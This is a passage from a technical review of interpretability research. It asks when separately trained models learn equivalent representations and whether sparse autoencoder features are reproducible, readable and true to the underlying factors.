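Each token gives one such equation. Now take *M* tokens and write their differences from the reference token as the columns of two square matrices, *L* for the first model and *L*′ for the second. The equations become *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*). If both matrices are invertible,

*f*(*x*) = *A* *f*′(*x*), with *A* = (*L*ᵀ)⁻¹*L*′ᵀ.

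The matrix *A* doesn't depend on *x*, so the same linear map works for every text.

Suppose *M* = 2 and the vocabulary contains only "cat", "dog" and "fish". After text *x*, both models give these tokens probabilities of 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5%, so the log-ratios to "cat" are 1 for "dog" and 2 for "fish". If the first model's token vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), then *f*(*x*) must be (1, 2). If the second model's are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), then *f*′(*x*) must be (1.5, −0.5). The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) turns *f*′(*x*) into *f*(*x*), and it would do the same after any other text.

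The theorem allows *A* to be any invertible matrix. We can multiply every *f*(*x*) by such a matrix, adjust the token vectors to compensate, and get a model with the same predictions. A linear probe would do equally well on both models, but their individual neurons needn't match.

The theorem also covers only the last layer, whereas interpretability researchers often study middle layers. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* describes identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using canonical correlation, which finds the linear maps that best align two sets of vectors and scores the match from 0 to 1. The last layers matched much better than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply because the four models have different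 widths and don't make identical predictions.

### Varied vectors rather than varied text

The proof depends on the diversity condition. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) defines this as requiring that the vectors *f*(*x*) span all *M* dimensions, and that the differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀) do too. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a representation with roughly a thousand dimensions, so it has more than enough tokens for the differences to span the space.

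The token vectors can meet this condition before training. Roeder and colleagues point out that if the weights start at random values, the probability of linearly dependent differences is zero. A model trained only on chess commentary could satisfy the condition as well as one trained on the web. The iVAE theorem instead requires independence among the vectors that describe how the environments change the true factors, so its condition is about the data.

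Varied text can still matter because the equation *f*(*x*) = *A* *f*′(*x*) holds only for texts on which the two models agree. If they agree on chess commentary but not on recipes, their representations of recipes could be unrelated. Training on broader text could therefore extend the range of texts on which the models have to match.

The predictions must also vary enough. Marconato and colleagues define a model's effective complexity as the number of dimensions of its representation that affect its predictions, and prove that models with identical predictions have the same effective complexity. If a model fits its training text perfectly, the diversity condition therefore requires the odds of the next token to vary in *M* independent ways across contexts. A single genre with a rich vocabulary might meet this requirement, but a corpus in which the next token was always one of the same three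 words could meet it only if *M* were at most 2.

When the condition fails, part of the representation is unconstrained. If the vector for "fish" in the first model were (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the second entry of *f*(*x*) would affect no prediction and could take any value. Marconato and colleagues prove that the parts that affect predictions are still linearly related across models, even models of different widths.

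Under suitable conditions, this result implies that a linear property holds in either all models with the same predictions or none of them. For example, if a linear function of one model's representation of a text gives its answer to the question "Is the text written in English?", the same is true of every other model with the same predictions. But these properties don't have to be meaningful. The difference between the representations of two strings of random characters could be parallel to the difference between those of two others, and the theorem would still apply.

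Models also seem to be more regular than the theorem implies. The theorem guarantees parallel directions only within the part of the space that affects predictions, yet researchers often see such directions in plots of the whole space. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these models, or that the training algorithm or architecture favours some of the possible representations.

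### Nearly identical predictions

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and none matches real text exactly. A softmax gives every token some probability, so a model assigns some probability even to sequences that never occur in real text. A model with a fixed number of dimensions may also be unable to represent the true distribution. The theorem is therefore useful in practice only if nearly equal predictions imply nearly equivalent representations.

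Whether they do depends on how we measure closeness. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Unlikely tokens therefore hardly affect it. Suppose two models agree on the probability of every token except "fish" and "dog". One gives "fish" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "dog" 1 in 100 million, and the other swaps these values. The KL divergence is only about 0.0009, but the log-ratio of "fish" to "dog" changes from 9.2 to −9.2, and the equations above determine the representation from such log-ratios.

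*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* gives a formal proof of this weakness. In a simple picture of the proof, token vectors are arranged around a circle, and each text's representation lies near the vector of its most likely next token. A second model has the same tokens in a different order around the circle, and each text's representation moves with its token. For a suitable reordering, no linear map turns one set of representations into the other. As the token vectors get longer, both models give almost all the probability to the same token for each text, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length grew from 3 to 18, while the mean canonical correlation between their representations never rose above 0.001.

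The same researchers looked for this effect in image classifiers with a two-dimensional final layer, trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one network, and between cars and horses in another. The networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This shows that equally good networks can have different representations. It doesn't show that networks with nearly identical predictions can, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1, far from zero. Squeezing ten categories into two dimensions also makes such rearrangements easy to spot and perhaps more likely. In the same paper, wider networks trained on a simple artificial task made more similar predictions and had more similar representations.

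Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a measure of closeness that does give a guarantee. They shift each model's logits to average zero, giving a list *u*(*x*) for one model and *u*′(*x*) for the other, and define the squared logit distance *d*² as the average of ‖*u*(*x*) − *u*′(*x*)‖² over inputs. Unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones. They prove that

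mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − *d*² / (*M*μ),

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the least variable of the *M* directions they use. If *M* = 10, μ = 2 and *d*² = 1, the correlation is at least 0.95. If μ is close to zero, the bound is worthless, so it isn't enough for a model's vectors to barely span the space.

A small KL divergence also limits the logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some minimum τ, but the limit is very loose:

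*d*² ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, and it would be far smaller in any useful model. Even at that value, a KL divergence of 0.001 allows a squared logit distance of about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ can't be improved much.

They tested the difference through distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". In one experiment, the teacher classified computer-generated pictures of birds into 33 classes and learned to represent attributes such as crest colour. The students saw only the teacher's outputs for the classes. Some learned to match the teacher's probabilities, using the KL divergence, and others its logits.

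| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear classifier | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student matching probabilities | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student matching logits (absolute differences) | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student matching logits (squared differences) | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give 3%. The student that matched probabilities classified birds slightly better than its teacher but lost almost all the linearly readable information about attributes. The students that matched logits recovered most of that information, so the scores of unlikely classes must have contained it. On ordinary photographs from 100 categories, matching logits raised the correlation from 0.52 to about 0.77.

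Nielsen and colleagues didn't test language models, but ordinary language-model training minimises cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's only by a constant. Such training therefore gives the weaker guarantee. Other researchers have found linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else, such as the early phase of training, may be responsible. The scores of unlikely tokens may also be mostly noise, and matching them would then preserve meaningless structure.

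### From a representation to human concepts

None of these theorems is about concepts, so applying them to concepts requires an assumption about how text arises. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden concepts such as topic, tense and sentiment generate both the context *x* and the next token *y*. Each concept takes one of a limited number of values, and the concepts can influence one another in any way. Once the concepts are known, the context gives no further information about the next token.

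Write *z* for a full combination of concept values. Bayes' rule then gives, for every *z*,

log *p*(*y* | *x*) = log *p*(*z* | *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *z*) − log *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*).

Average this over *z* with weights *p*(*z* | *y*), and subtract the same equation for a reference token *y*₀. The left side becomes *f*(*x*)·[*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)], as before. On the right, the first term becomes a weighted sum of the values log *p*(*z* | *x*), with weights *p*(*z* | *y*) − *p*(*z* | *y*₀). The second becomes a constant that doesn't depend on the context. The third is a remainder. If it is negligible and the diversity condition holds, we can solve for the representation:

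*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* [log *p*(*z* | *x*)] + *b*.

The last layer would then be a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text so far. This would explain why a linear probe can detect whether a text is in French, and why adding a fixed vector to a representation can change one concept without changing the others.

In this version, the list of log-probabilities has one entry for every combination of concept values, so 20 yes-or-no concepts produce more than a million entries. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive a version with one entry for each value of each concept, which reduces the list to 40. Their theorem has three conditions:

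- The model's token vectors satisfy the diversity condition.
- The context almost determines the concepts, so that the remaining uncertainty *H*(*z* | *x*) is close to zero.
- Changing from one of the chosen tokens to another hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts. The total variation distance between *p*(*z* | *y*) and *p*(*z* | *y*₀), which ranges from 0 to 1, must become small compared with 1/|log(1 − e^(−*H*))|.

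Even then, *A* is unknown. If the list of concept values is longer than the representation, many different lists fit the same vector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and also assume that only a few concepts are active in any text. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it applies the sparsity penalty to approximate probabilities, because a log-probability of zero means a concept is certainly present, not absent. The theorem alone doesn't separate the concepts, so the result depends on whether the sparsity assumption is right.

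### How realistic the assumptions are

The assumption that concepts screen off the context is demanding, because the concepts must include every detail of the text that affects the next token. If a novel calls a character Ottoline, the next mention of her depends on that name, so the name must be one of the concepts. So must a phone number the text has just quoted, or the first half of a word that the next token will complete. The list of concepts can include all this, but it then starts to look like a copy of the text rather than a short list of properties people would recognise.

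It is also doubtful that contexts nearly determine the concepts. After "She walked to the bank", the topic could be money or rivers. Liu and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that a speaker's intent or tone may never show in the text. They therefore allow an imperfect link between concepts and text, but their approximation becomes accurate only as the ambiguity disappears. The theorem thus offers the least support for concepts such as hidden intentions.

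The condition on tokens is the hardest to accept. If *H* is 0.01, the total variation distance must be small compared with 0.22. But "king" and "queen" imply different genders, so the distance between them is close to 1, whatever else they have in common. Liu and colleagues argue that the distance should usually be small because each token relates to only a few concepts, but a difference in one concept is enough to make it large. Only *M* + 1 tokens need to satisfy the condition, but in a large model that means thousands of tokens that reveal almost the same thing about the concepts. The differences *p*(*z* | *y*) − *p*(*z* | *y*₀) are also the weights on the concept terms in the derivation, so making them small shrinks those terms as well as the remainder, and it isn't clear that the concepts would still dominate.

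The experiments test the theorems' consequences, not these assumptions. In simulations with known binary concepts, the 2025 paper reports that linear classifiers recovered the concepts better when the data had more observed variables and therefore determined the concepts more fully. For real language models, Liu and colleagues used 27 sets of text pairs, with the texts in each set differing in a single concept. For each set, they computed the direction between the two sides and trained a linear classifier to distinguish them. In Llama 2 and Pythia models, each classifier aligned with its own direction much more than with the others, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence, because the classifiers were trained on the same pairs that defined the directions, and unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular anyway.

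The 2026 paper compares the new method with sparse autoencoders on the same 27 contrasts, in five models from three families. The best-matching features from the new method's best variant had an average correlation of about 0.70–0.80 with the output of supervised classifiers, compared with about 0.60–0.70 for those from sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the new method often did better, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The theory may therefore have led to a somewhat better tool. But the supervised classifiers are linear too, so the comparison assumes that concepts can be read linearly, and people chose all 27 contrasts in advance.

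### Do different models converge?

Exact theorems may matter less if different models develop similar representations in practice. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argued that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data. One of their arguments is that a representation that works for many tasks must also work for any few of them, so adding a task can shrink the set of representations that work but cannot enlarge it. This set should therefore be smallest for general-purpose models, which face the most tasks.

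The argument links diversity with agreement between models, but diversity can reduce the number of representations that work without leaving only one. If later layers or probes read a representation linearly, any invertible linear map of it works just as well, however many tasks there are. The yes-or-no tasks that Vafidis and colleagues studied had the same limit, since even an unlimited number of random boundaries left the axes undetermined. The argument also doesn't address which of the working representations training finds.

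How much models' representations converge depends on the measure. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Huh's team found limited convergence with standard linear measures and more with one that checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in two models. Shared neighbours don't guarantee that a concept's direction in one model has a counterpart in the other. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that if close predictions do reliably lead to similar representations, the similarity is probably non-linear in a similar way.

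Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, restates the hypothesis in terms of outputs. A linear change of coordinates can alter the distances between a model's activations while leaving every prediction the same. Picozzi therefore compared the model's next-token distributions for each pair of contexts, using the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard distance between probability distributions. He then tested whether different models rank the pairs in the same order by this distance.

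Across ten models of three types, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, the average rank agreement was 0.88 for outputs. For distances between activations, it was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last layer. At least 98% of the output agreement remained after controlling for spelling or for the best predictor based on short word sequences. Models that predict the same kind of text well should have similar output distributions, so good prediction partly explains the high output agreement. The lower activation figures are the relevant ones for finding features, and they allow for much larger differences between models.

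Some of the shared structure carries meaning. A linear probe for eight semantic categories, trained on one model and applied to another, was right 66% of the time, compared with 72% within the same model and 12.5% by chance. Picozzi also compared language models with a vision model trained without any text. Their representations had a rank agreement of 0.39, and 84% of the association remained after controlling for which words occur together. This result is closest to the original hypothesis, because the two kinds of model learned from different kinds of data. But 0.39 is far from a shared representation, and both kinds of data reflect people's choices about what to write about or photograph.

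### Agreement about the wrong factors

Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that they had recovered the factors behind the data. Agents trained on ordinary CoinRun levels could all learn to represent "the end of the level" instead of the coin, and adding more agents would only make their agreement look more convincing. Vision models may already share such errors, since small and large CLIP models had almost the same weakness with unusual pairings in Qu and Xie's tests.

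Picozzi's experiments support this concern. He created eight pairs of artificial languages with identical word frequencies but different rules for which word comes next, and trained three kinds of network on each language. Changing the language shifted the networks' output geometry by more than 99% of the intended amount, measured as squared distance, while changing the type of network hardly affected it. So the structure that models share seems to come mainly from their training text. If two factors always occur together in that text, every model could represent them as one.

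Artificial languages would also allow a more direct test, because their designers know the hidden factors. A researcher could create one language in which two factors always change together and another in which they vary independently, train several networks on each, and measure how similar the networks' representations are. The next step would be to test linear probes for each factor on new sentences in which the factors differ. If the representations were equally similar across networks in both languages but the probes worked only in the second, the varied data would be responsible for separating the factors, and similarity between networks would not be evidence that they had separated them.

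## Whether a reproducible feature is also an interpretable one

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same network often gives a different dictionary, so a feature that appears in only one run could be an accident of that run. Even when a feature appears in every run, people may not be able to understand it, it may not match the factors behind the data, or the network may not use it.

### How much two SAEs have in common

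Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. The order of entries in an SAE's dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired the entries of two dictionaries using an algorithm that maximizes the average similarity between partners. They did this once for the encoder vectors, which determine when each entry is active, and once for the decoder vectors, which are the directions the entries add to the reconstruction. They counted an entry as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

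Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with a dictionary of about 32,000 entries, shared 42% of their entries. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

Many of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test of how well descriptions predict activity, well above the average of 0.72. Yet its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10, so anyone who had trained only that SAE would probably have missed this feature.

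Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. Their best SAEs for Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80 between paired entries. This average measures something different from the 42% share, since two dictionaries could average 0.80 even if a fifth of their entries had nothing in common. But that doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because about 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58. They also compared only decoder vectors, used half as many entries, studied activations from a different part of the model, and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results.

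The two teams disagree about the stability of TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active entries and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found them less stable than SAEs trained with a penalty on total activity, while Song and colleagues found them among the most stable. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the SAEs trained with the standard penalty had more entries that were rarely active, which lowered their average stability. That may explain part of the disagreement, but it isn't clear which result would hold for other models and settings.

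Rare features are the hardest to reproduce. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, entries that were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most active ones. This may be because common features take up a disproportionate share of the entries. In experiments on artificial data, SAEs with too few entries for all the features allocated entries to groups of features in proportion to *p*^1.4, where *p* is the group's frequency, so a group ten times as common got about 25 times as many. If broad training gives a model many more rare features, a larger share of its features may be hard to recover consistently.

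A bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. With 160 entries for 80 true features, the SAEs matched the true features closely (0.95) but matched one another less well (0.77), because several entries could match the same feature well.

### One dictionary, two descriptions

Even a perfectly stable dictionary does not determine the code, which is the list of entries active for a given input and their strengths. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and equally accurate reconstructions but different codes.

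For example, suppose a dictionary contains four directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and an SAE can use at most two at once. It can rebuild the activation (1.4, 1.4) exactly from the first two, each at strength 1.4, or from the last two, each at strength 1. If the entries stood for "French", "legal", "formal" and "old", an SAE using the first pair would label a text French and legal, while one using the second pair would label the same text formal and old.

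A condition from signal processing, the restricted isometry property, rules this out. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

for some δ below 1 and every code *z* with few active entries. In plain terms, any small group of entries must be nearly at right angles to one another, so that combining them roughly preserves length. In the example, the difference between the two codes is (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1), which has a length of about 2.4. But the dictionary turns it into a vector of length zero, because both codes rebuild the same activation. If the property held for every group of four entries, no such difference could vanish and the code would be unique.

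Nobody can check every group in a realistic dictionary. With 4,096 entries, there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible groups of 40. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the property only for groups that occur in the data, formed by combining the active entries of any two inputs. This is one of four ingredients in their theorem:

- The SAE reconstructs activations accurately.
- The data sample the space of activations densely enough.
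- Entries that occur together point in sufficiently different directions, which is the relaxed restricted isometry property.
- Concepts occur together in sufficiently varied combinations.

When all four hold, any two SAEs trained on the data must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to the order and sign of the entries.

### Why concepts must sometimes occur apart

The fourth ingredient, a form of diversity, is that every entry must have two inputs whose active entries have only that one in common. If "red" and "square" are active together at varying strengths, the activations fill a plane, which many pairs of directions could describe equally well. But inputs that are red and large fill a different plane, and the two planes meet only along the direction for "red". Lee and colleagues separate latent factors in much the same way, except that they intersect the spaces for different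 environments, whereas an SAE relies on different combinations of active entries.

If red shapes are always square and squares are always red, no such intersection can isolate either concept. When the strengths of the two features vary independently, the SAE can replace the true directions with others in the same plane and still use only two entries. When the strengths rise and fall together, the activations lie along one line. A single "red square" entry then fits them perfectly and is sparser than separate entries for red and square, so the pressure towards sparsity favours the wrong answer. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no unsupervised method based on reconstruction can reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions. Every run could therefore learn the same merged feature, which people would find easy to describe.

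The strengths must also vary within each combination. Nelson and colleagues originally assumed that each set of active entries had at least one sufficiently varied batch of examples. After a conference accepted the paper, they used OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra to help translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They found that the assumption was too weak, because the varied examples must also share a set of active entries in the second SAE.

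Suppose two entries in the first SAE always have strengths in a ratio of either 2:1 or 1:2. Together, these examples span a plane and satisfy the original assumption. But the second SAE might use one set of entries for the 2:1 examples and another for the 1:2 examples. Each set would then cover only a line, so the proof couldn't match either set to the first SAE's plane.

The new assumption requires the strengths to fill a region with some area, or some volume when more entries are active. The second SAE has a finite number of possible sets of entries, so at least one must cover a part of the region that has area. That part contains examples with different ratios, which the proof needs. Nelson and colleagues regard the cases this assumption excludes as pathological. They did the volume argument on paper, and Lean checks the steps that follow. The Lean check also showed that the theorem needs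 less variety in one respect, because it doesn't require every pair of concepts to appear in two inputs with no active entries in common.

### How stable the improved SAEs are

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the TopK SAE, adding each to the previous ones. First they allowed negative strengths, so one entry could represent two opposite concepts. Then they penalised departures from the restricted isometry property. Finally, they used an encoder that refines the code over several steps. In the table, code overlap is the number of entries active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

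| SAE | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Code overlap, Pythia-160M | Dictionary similarity, DINOv2 | Code overlap, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| With negative strengths | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| With multi-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The standard TopK SAEs for Pythia had about the same dictionary similarity as Song and colleagues reported. But their codes had an overlap of 0.40, which means that two SAEs shared only about 23 of the 40 entries each used per input. Allowing negative strengths alone raised this number to about 31. The isometry penalty, which follows most directly from the theorem, helped with the vision model DINOv2 but not with Pythia. The multi-step encoder gave the most accurate reconstructions but the least stable codes. But on artificial data with randomly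 chosen directions, the version with all three changes reached an overlap of 0.997.

The theorem probably doesn't apply to any of the SAEs trained on real activations, because it requires very accurate reconstruction. The largest permitted error is

ε = ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√*k*(α + 2)),

where *k* is the number of active entries, ζ measures how varied their strengths are, and α depends on δ and is at most 1. Nelson and colleagues scaled activations to length 1, so ζ can't be much more than 1. Even if all the entries were exactly at right angles, an SAE with 40 active entries could have an error of only about 0.007 on any input. The most accurate SAE for Pythia had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.38.

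Greater stability also didn't make known concepts easier to detect. On a test of how well an SAE's entries detect concepts that researchers chose in advance, all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 for Pythia, although their code overlaps ranged from 0.38 to 0.63.

### A theorem about recovering the true features

Two SAEs can agree with each other and both be wrong. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a particular training algorithm recovers the true features, provided that the data come from their statistical model. In this model, each activation is a sum

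*x* = Σᵢ *h*ᵢ*v*ᵢ,

where the *v*ᵢ are the true features and only a few of the strengths *h*ᵢ are above zero. In their example, a sentence about a muddy footprint and a broken window leads a language model to combine the two corresponding features and predict the word "burglary". The algorithm adjusts each SAE neuron's bias, which sets its threshold for becoming active, so that activity stays sparse but no neuron stops responding altogether.

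Nelson and colleagues' theorem covers any two SAEs that meet its conditions, but doesn't show that training will produce such SAEs or that their features will be the true ones. Chen and colleagues' theorem guarantees both, but only if the network's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. A modified version of the algorithm learned more consistent features than standard methods on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody knows that model's true features, so the experiment could test only whether the learned features were consistent, not whether they were correct.

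### Thousands of readable explanations

The problem also occurs outside SAEs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list many thousands of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Researchers searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first method, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that give all the right answers by themselves, and then interpreted each neuron in them as a logic gate. In the XOR network, they found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each. In the algorithm-first method, they started from a logical formula and looked for neurons that play the role of its intermediate steps. They tested each match by replacing the neurons' activations with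 those from another input and checking that the output changed as the formula predicts. They tried only two formulas this way and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. All of these explanations are readable, but most are incompatible with one another.

Méloux and colleagues also tested whether the training distribution affects the number of explanations. They trained 100 small networks on logic gates, with random frequencies for the four possible inputs. They used entropy to measure how evenly the inputs were distributed. It ranged from 0.8 bits to 2 bits, the value when all four inputs are equally common.

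| Explanations per network | Change for each extra bit of entropy | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | −326 | 0.001 |
| Interpretations per circuit | +1,235 | 0.029 |
| Total circuit interpretations | −174,000 | 0.018 |
| Algorithms | −0.21 | 0.857 |
| Total algorithm matches | −0.17 | 0.974 |

Less balanced data gave more circuits but fewer interpretations of each, and more interpretations in total. Balance had no significant effect on the algorithm-first results. The size of the effect on the number of circuits is uncertain. The fitted line predicts about −96 circuits for perfectly balanced data, which is impossible, so the relationship can't be linear over the whole range, and a few very unbalanced cases may have had a large influence on the fit. Every network trained on all four inputs, so the experiment varied the balance of the data but not its coverage of input combinations.

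Task diversity had a clearer effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell with both methods as the gates increased from one to four, but adding more made no significant further difference. By contrast, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

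### Readable features in random networks

SAEs can produce readable features even from untrained language models with random weights. For the largest model that Heap and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the automated readability scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In the smallest models, random weights scored noticeably lower.

A control experiment suggests that this readability came from each word having a consistent representation. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. A network with random weights still processes each word consistently, so an SAE can find a feature for "lion" that reflects something real about the text but nothing the network learned from training.

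Heap and colleagues did find an effect of training when they used a different measure, which was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it did not, and features tended to respond to only one or a few words. Studies of whether diverse training makes features more interpretable should therefore compare each trained model with a random one, and measure abstraction as well as readability.

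### The SAE has training data too

The diversity hypothesis is about a network's training data. An SAE has its own training data, the activations that the network produces for some set of inputs. If these inputs are narrow, the SAE can make the network's features look more mixed than they are. Suppose a language model has learned separate directions for "fever" and "infection" from broad text. If researchers train the SAE on hospital notes in which the two always occur together, it may learn a single merged feature. But if the model represents both with one direction, no choice of texts will enable an SAE to separate them.

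In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data and then its variety. They compared SAEs trained on small random samples with SAEs trained on 500 million activations, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared entry. For one type of SAE on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of entries were shared at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the 500-million level even with the smallest samples. More data made features more reproducible, but automated readability scores didn't consistently improve.

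Even these percentages may be too high, because the two SAEs may have started from the same random weights, which would make them more similar than independently trained ones. Ghosh and colleagues describe three examples of paired entries, and two of the pairs have the same position in both dictionaries. With tens of thousands of entries, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights.

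Ghosh and colleagues increased the variety of their SAE training data without increasing its volume by selecting activations as far as possible from those already chosen. In 79% of comparisons, the resulting SAEs had higher readability scores than SAEs trained on random samples of the same size, but they reconstructed activations less accurately. The selection also favoured unusually large activations, with an average length 29% greater than normal in the smallest sample. Features of these activations may simply be easier to describe. The result shows that diverse SAE data can raise readability scores even when the underlying model stays the same, so researchers comparing models need to keep the SAE data constant. But the same data can still suit one model better than another, as may have happened when Colin and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same labelled photographs.

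### Which properties imply which

If every run recovered all the true features, the runs would agree. Widespread disagreement therefore shows that some runs have missed or distorted something, but not that any particular feature is false. For example, an SAE with room for only 80 of 800 true features might learn a different 80 in each run. Agreement doesn't show that features are true either, because every run can merge two concepts that always occur together.

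Reproducible features tend to be more readable. Paulo and Belrose found that entries shared by more SAEs had better descriptions on average. But the feature for court citations was readable even though it appeared in only one of the two SAEs. A reproducible feature can also be unreadable, even if it matches a true factor, as in the earlier example of the machine with two dials.

Whether the network uses a feature is a separate question, because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations without any information about what later layers do with them. Barez and colleagues recommend three tests: removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the corresponding behaviour, and the effects should be limited to that concept. A feature that nobody can describe may still influence the output, but researchers can't test whether its effects match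 a concept until they have one in mind. A readable feature can also fail the removal test because other features carry the same information. Passing causal tests doesn't make an explanation unique, as the 159 matches in the XOR network show.

The main benefit of reproducibility for someone interpreting a network is that feature descriptions remain useful after an SAE is retrained. Song and colleagues point out that researchers can match a consistent feature across SAEs and reuse or refine its description instead of starting again. With the 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose measured, anyone who retrained the SAE would have to interpret more than half of its features from scratch.

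## What this predicts for frontier systems

Evidence from small networks, image classifiers and game-playing agents suggests four predictions about frontier models, the most capable AI systems. None has been tested decisively. Developers disclose little about how varied their training is, and most relevant experiments use much smaller models.

### What developers disclose about training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the training of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model with different safeguards. Anthropic pretrained the model on a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, with duplicates removed. It then trained the model to be an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards it. The tasks included writing software, solving mathematical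 problems and operating a computer through its screen.

Developers call each of these task settings an environment, but it may not be one in the theorists' sense, because the tools and the display can change between settings, as if each factory had its own camera.

Pretraining data is probably more diverse than RL data. Web text combines subjects, styles and languages in a huge number of ways, whereas RL covers many tasks but each environment tends to repeat the same tools, layout and grading method. This is an inference, because the proportions are not public. According to the news article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic did not disclose the training data or methods for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Outsiders need the data to count the combinations of properties a model was trained on, which is possible for OLMo, a family of smaller models with public training data.

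### Properties that vary independently

The theorems about varied environments and the uniqueness theorem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggest that models will represent properties that vary independently in training as separate directions, and that researchers will find these directions again in other models. Being in French and being about law could be two such properties of a text, because all four combinations are common online.

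Linear identifiability does not determine the angle between the two directions, so the angle may differ between models. A suitable linear map from one model to another should still preserve the ability to read each property separately.

Picozzi's probe for eight semantic categories provides some support. When he used only the geometry that the models shared, the probe was right 70% of the time on a new model, nearly as often as within a single model. It did worse than chance when he used only what was specific to each model. So the categories are part of what models share, but nobody checked whether they had varied independently in the training text.

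Features can also be stable within one model's training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared a direction for "being evaluated" across four training stages of two OLMo models. The directions from the three stages after pretraining had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other. Their similarity to the pretrained model's direction was about 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. But the later stages build on the earlier ones, so this is much weaker evidence than agreement between models trained separately.

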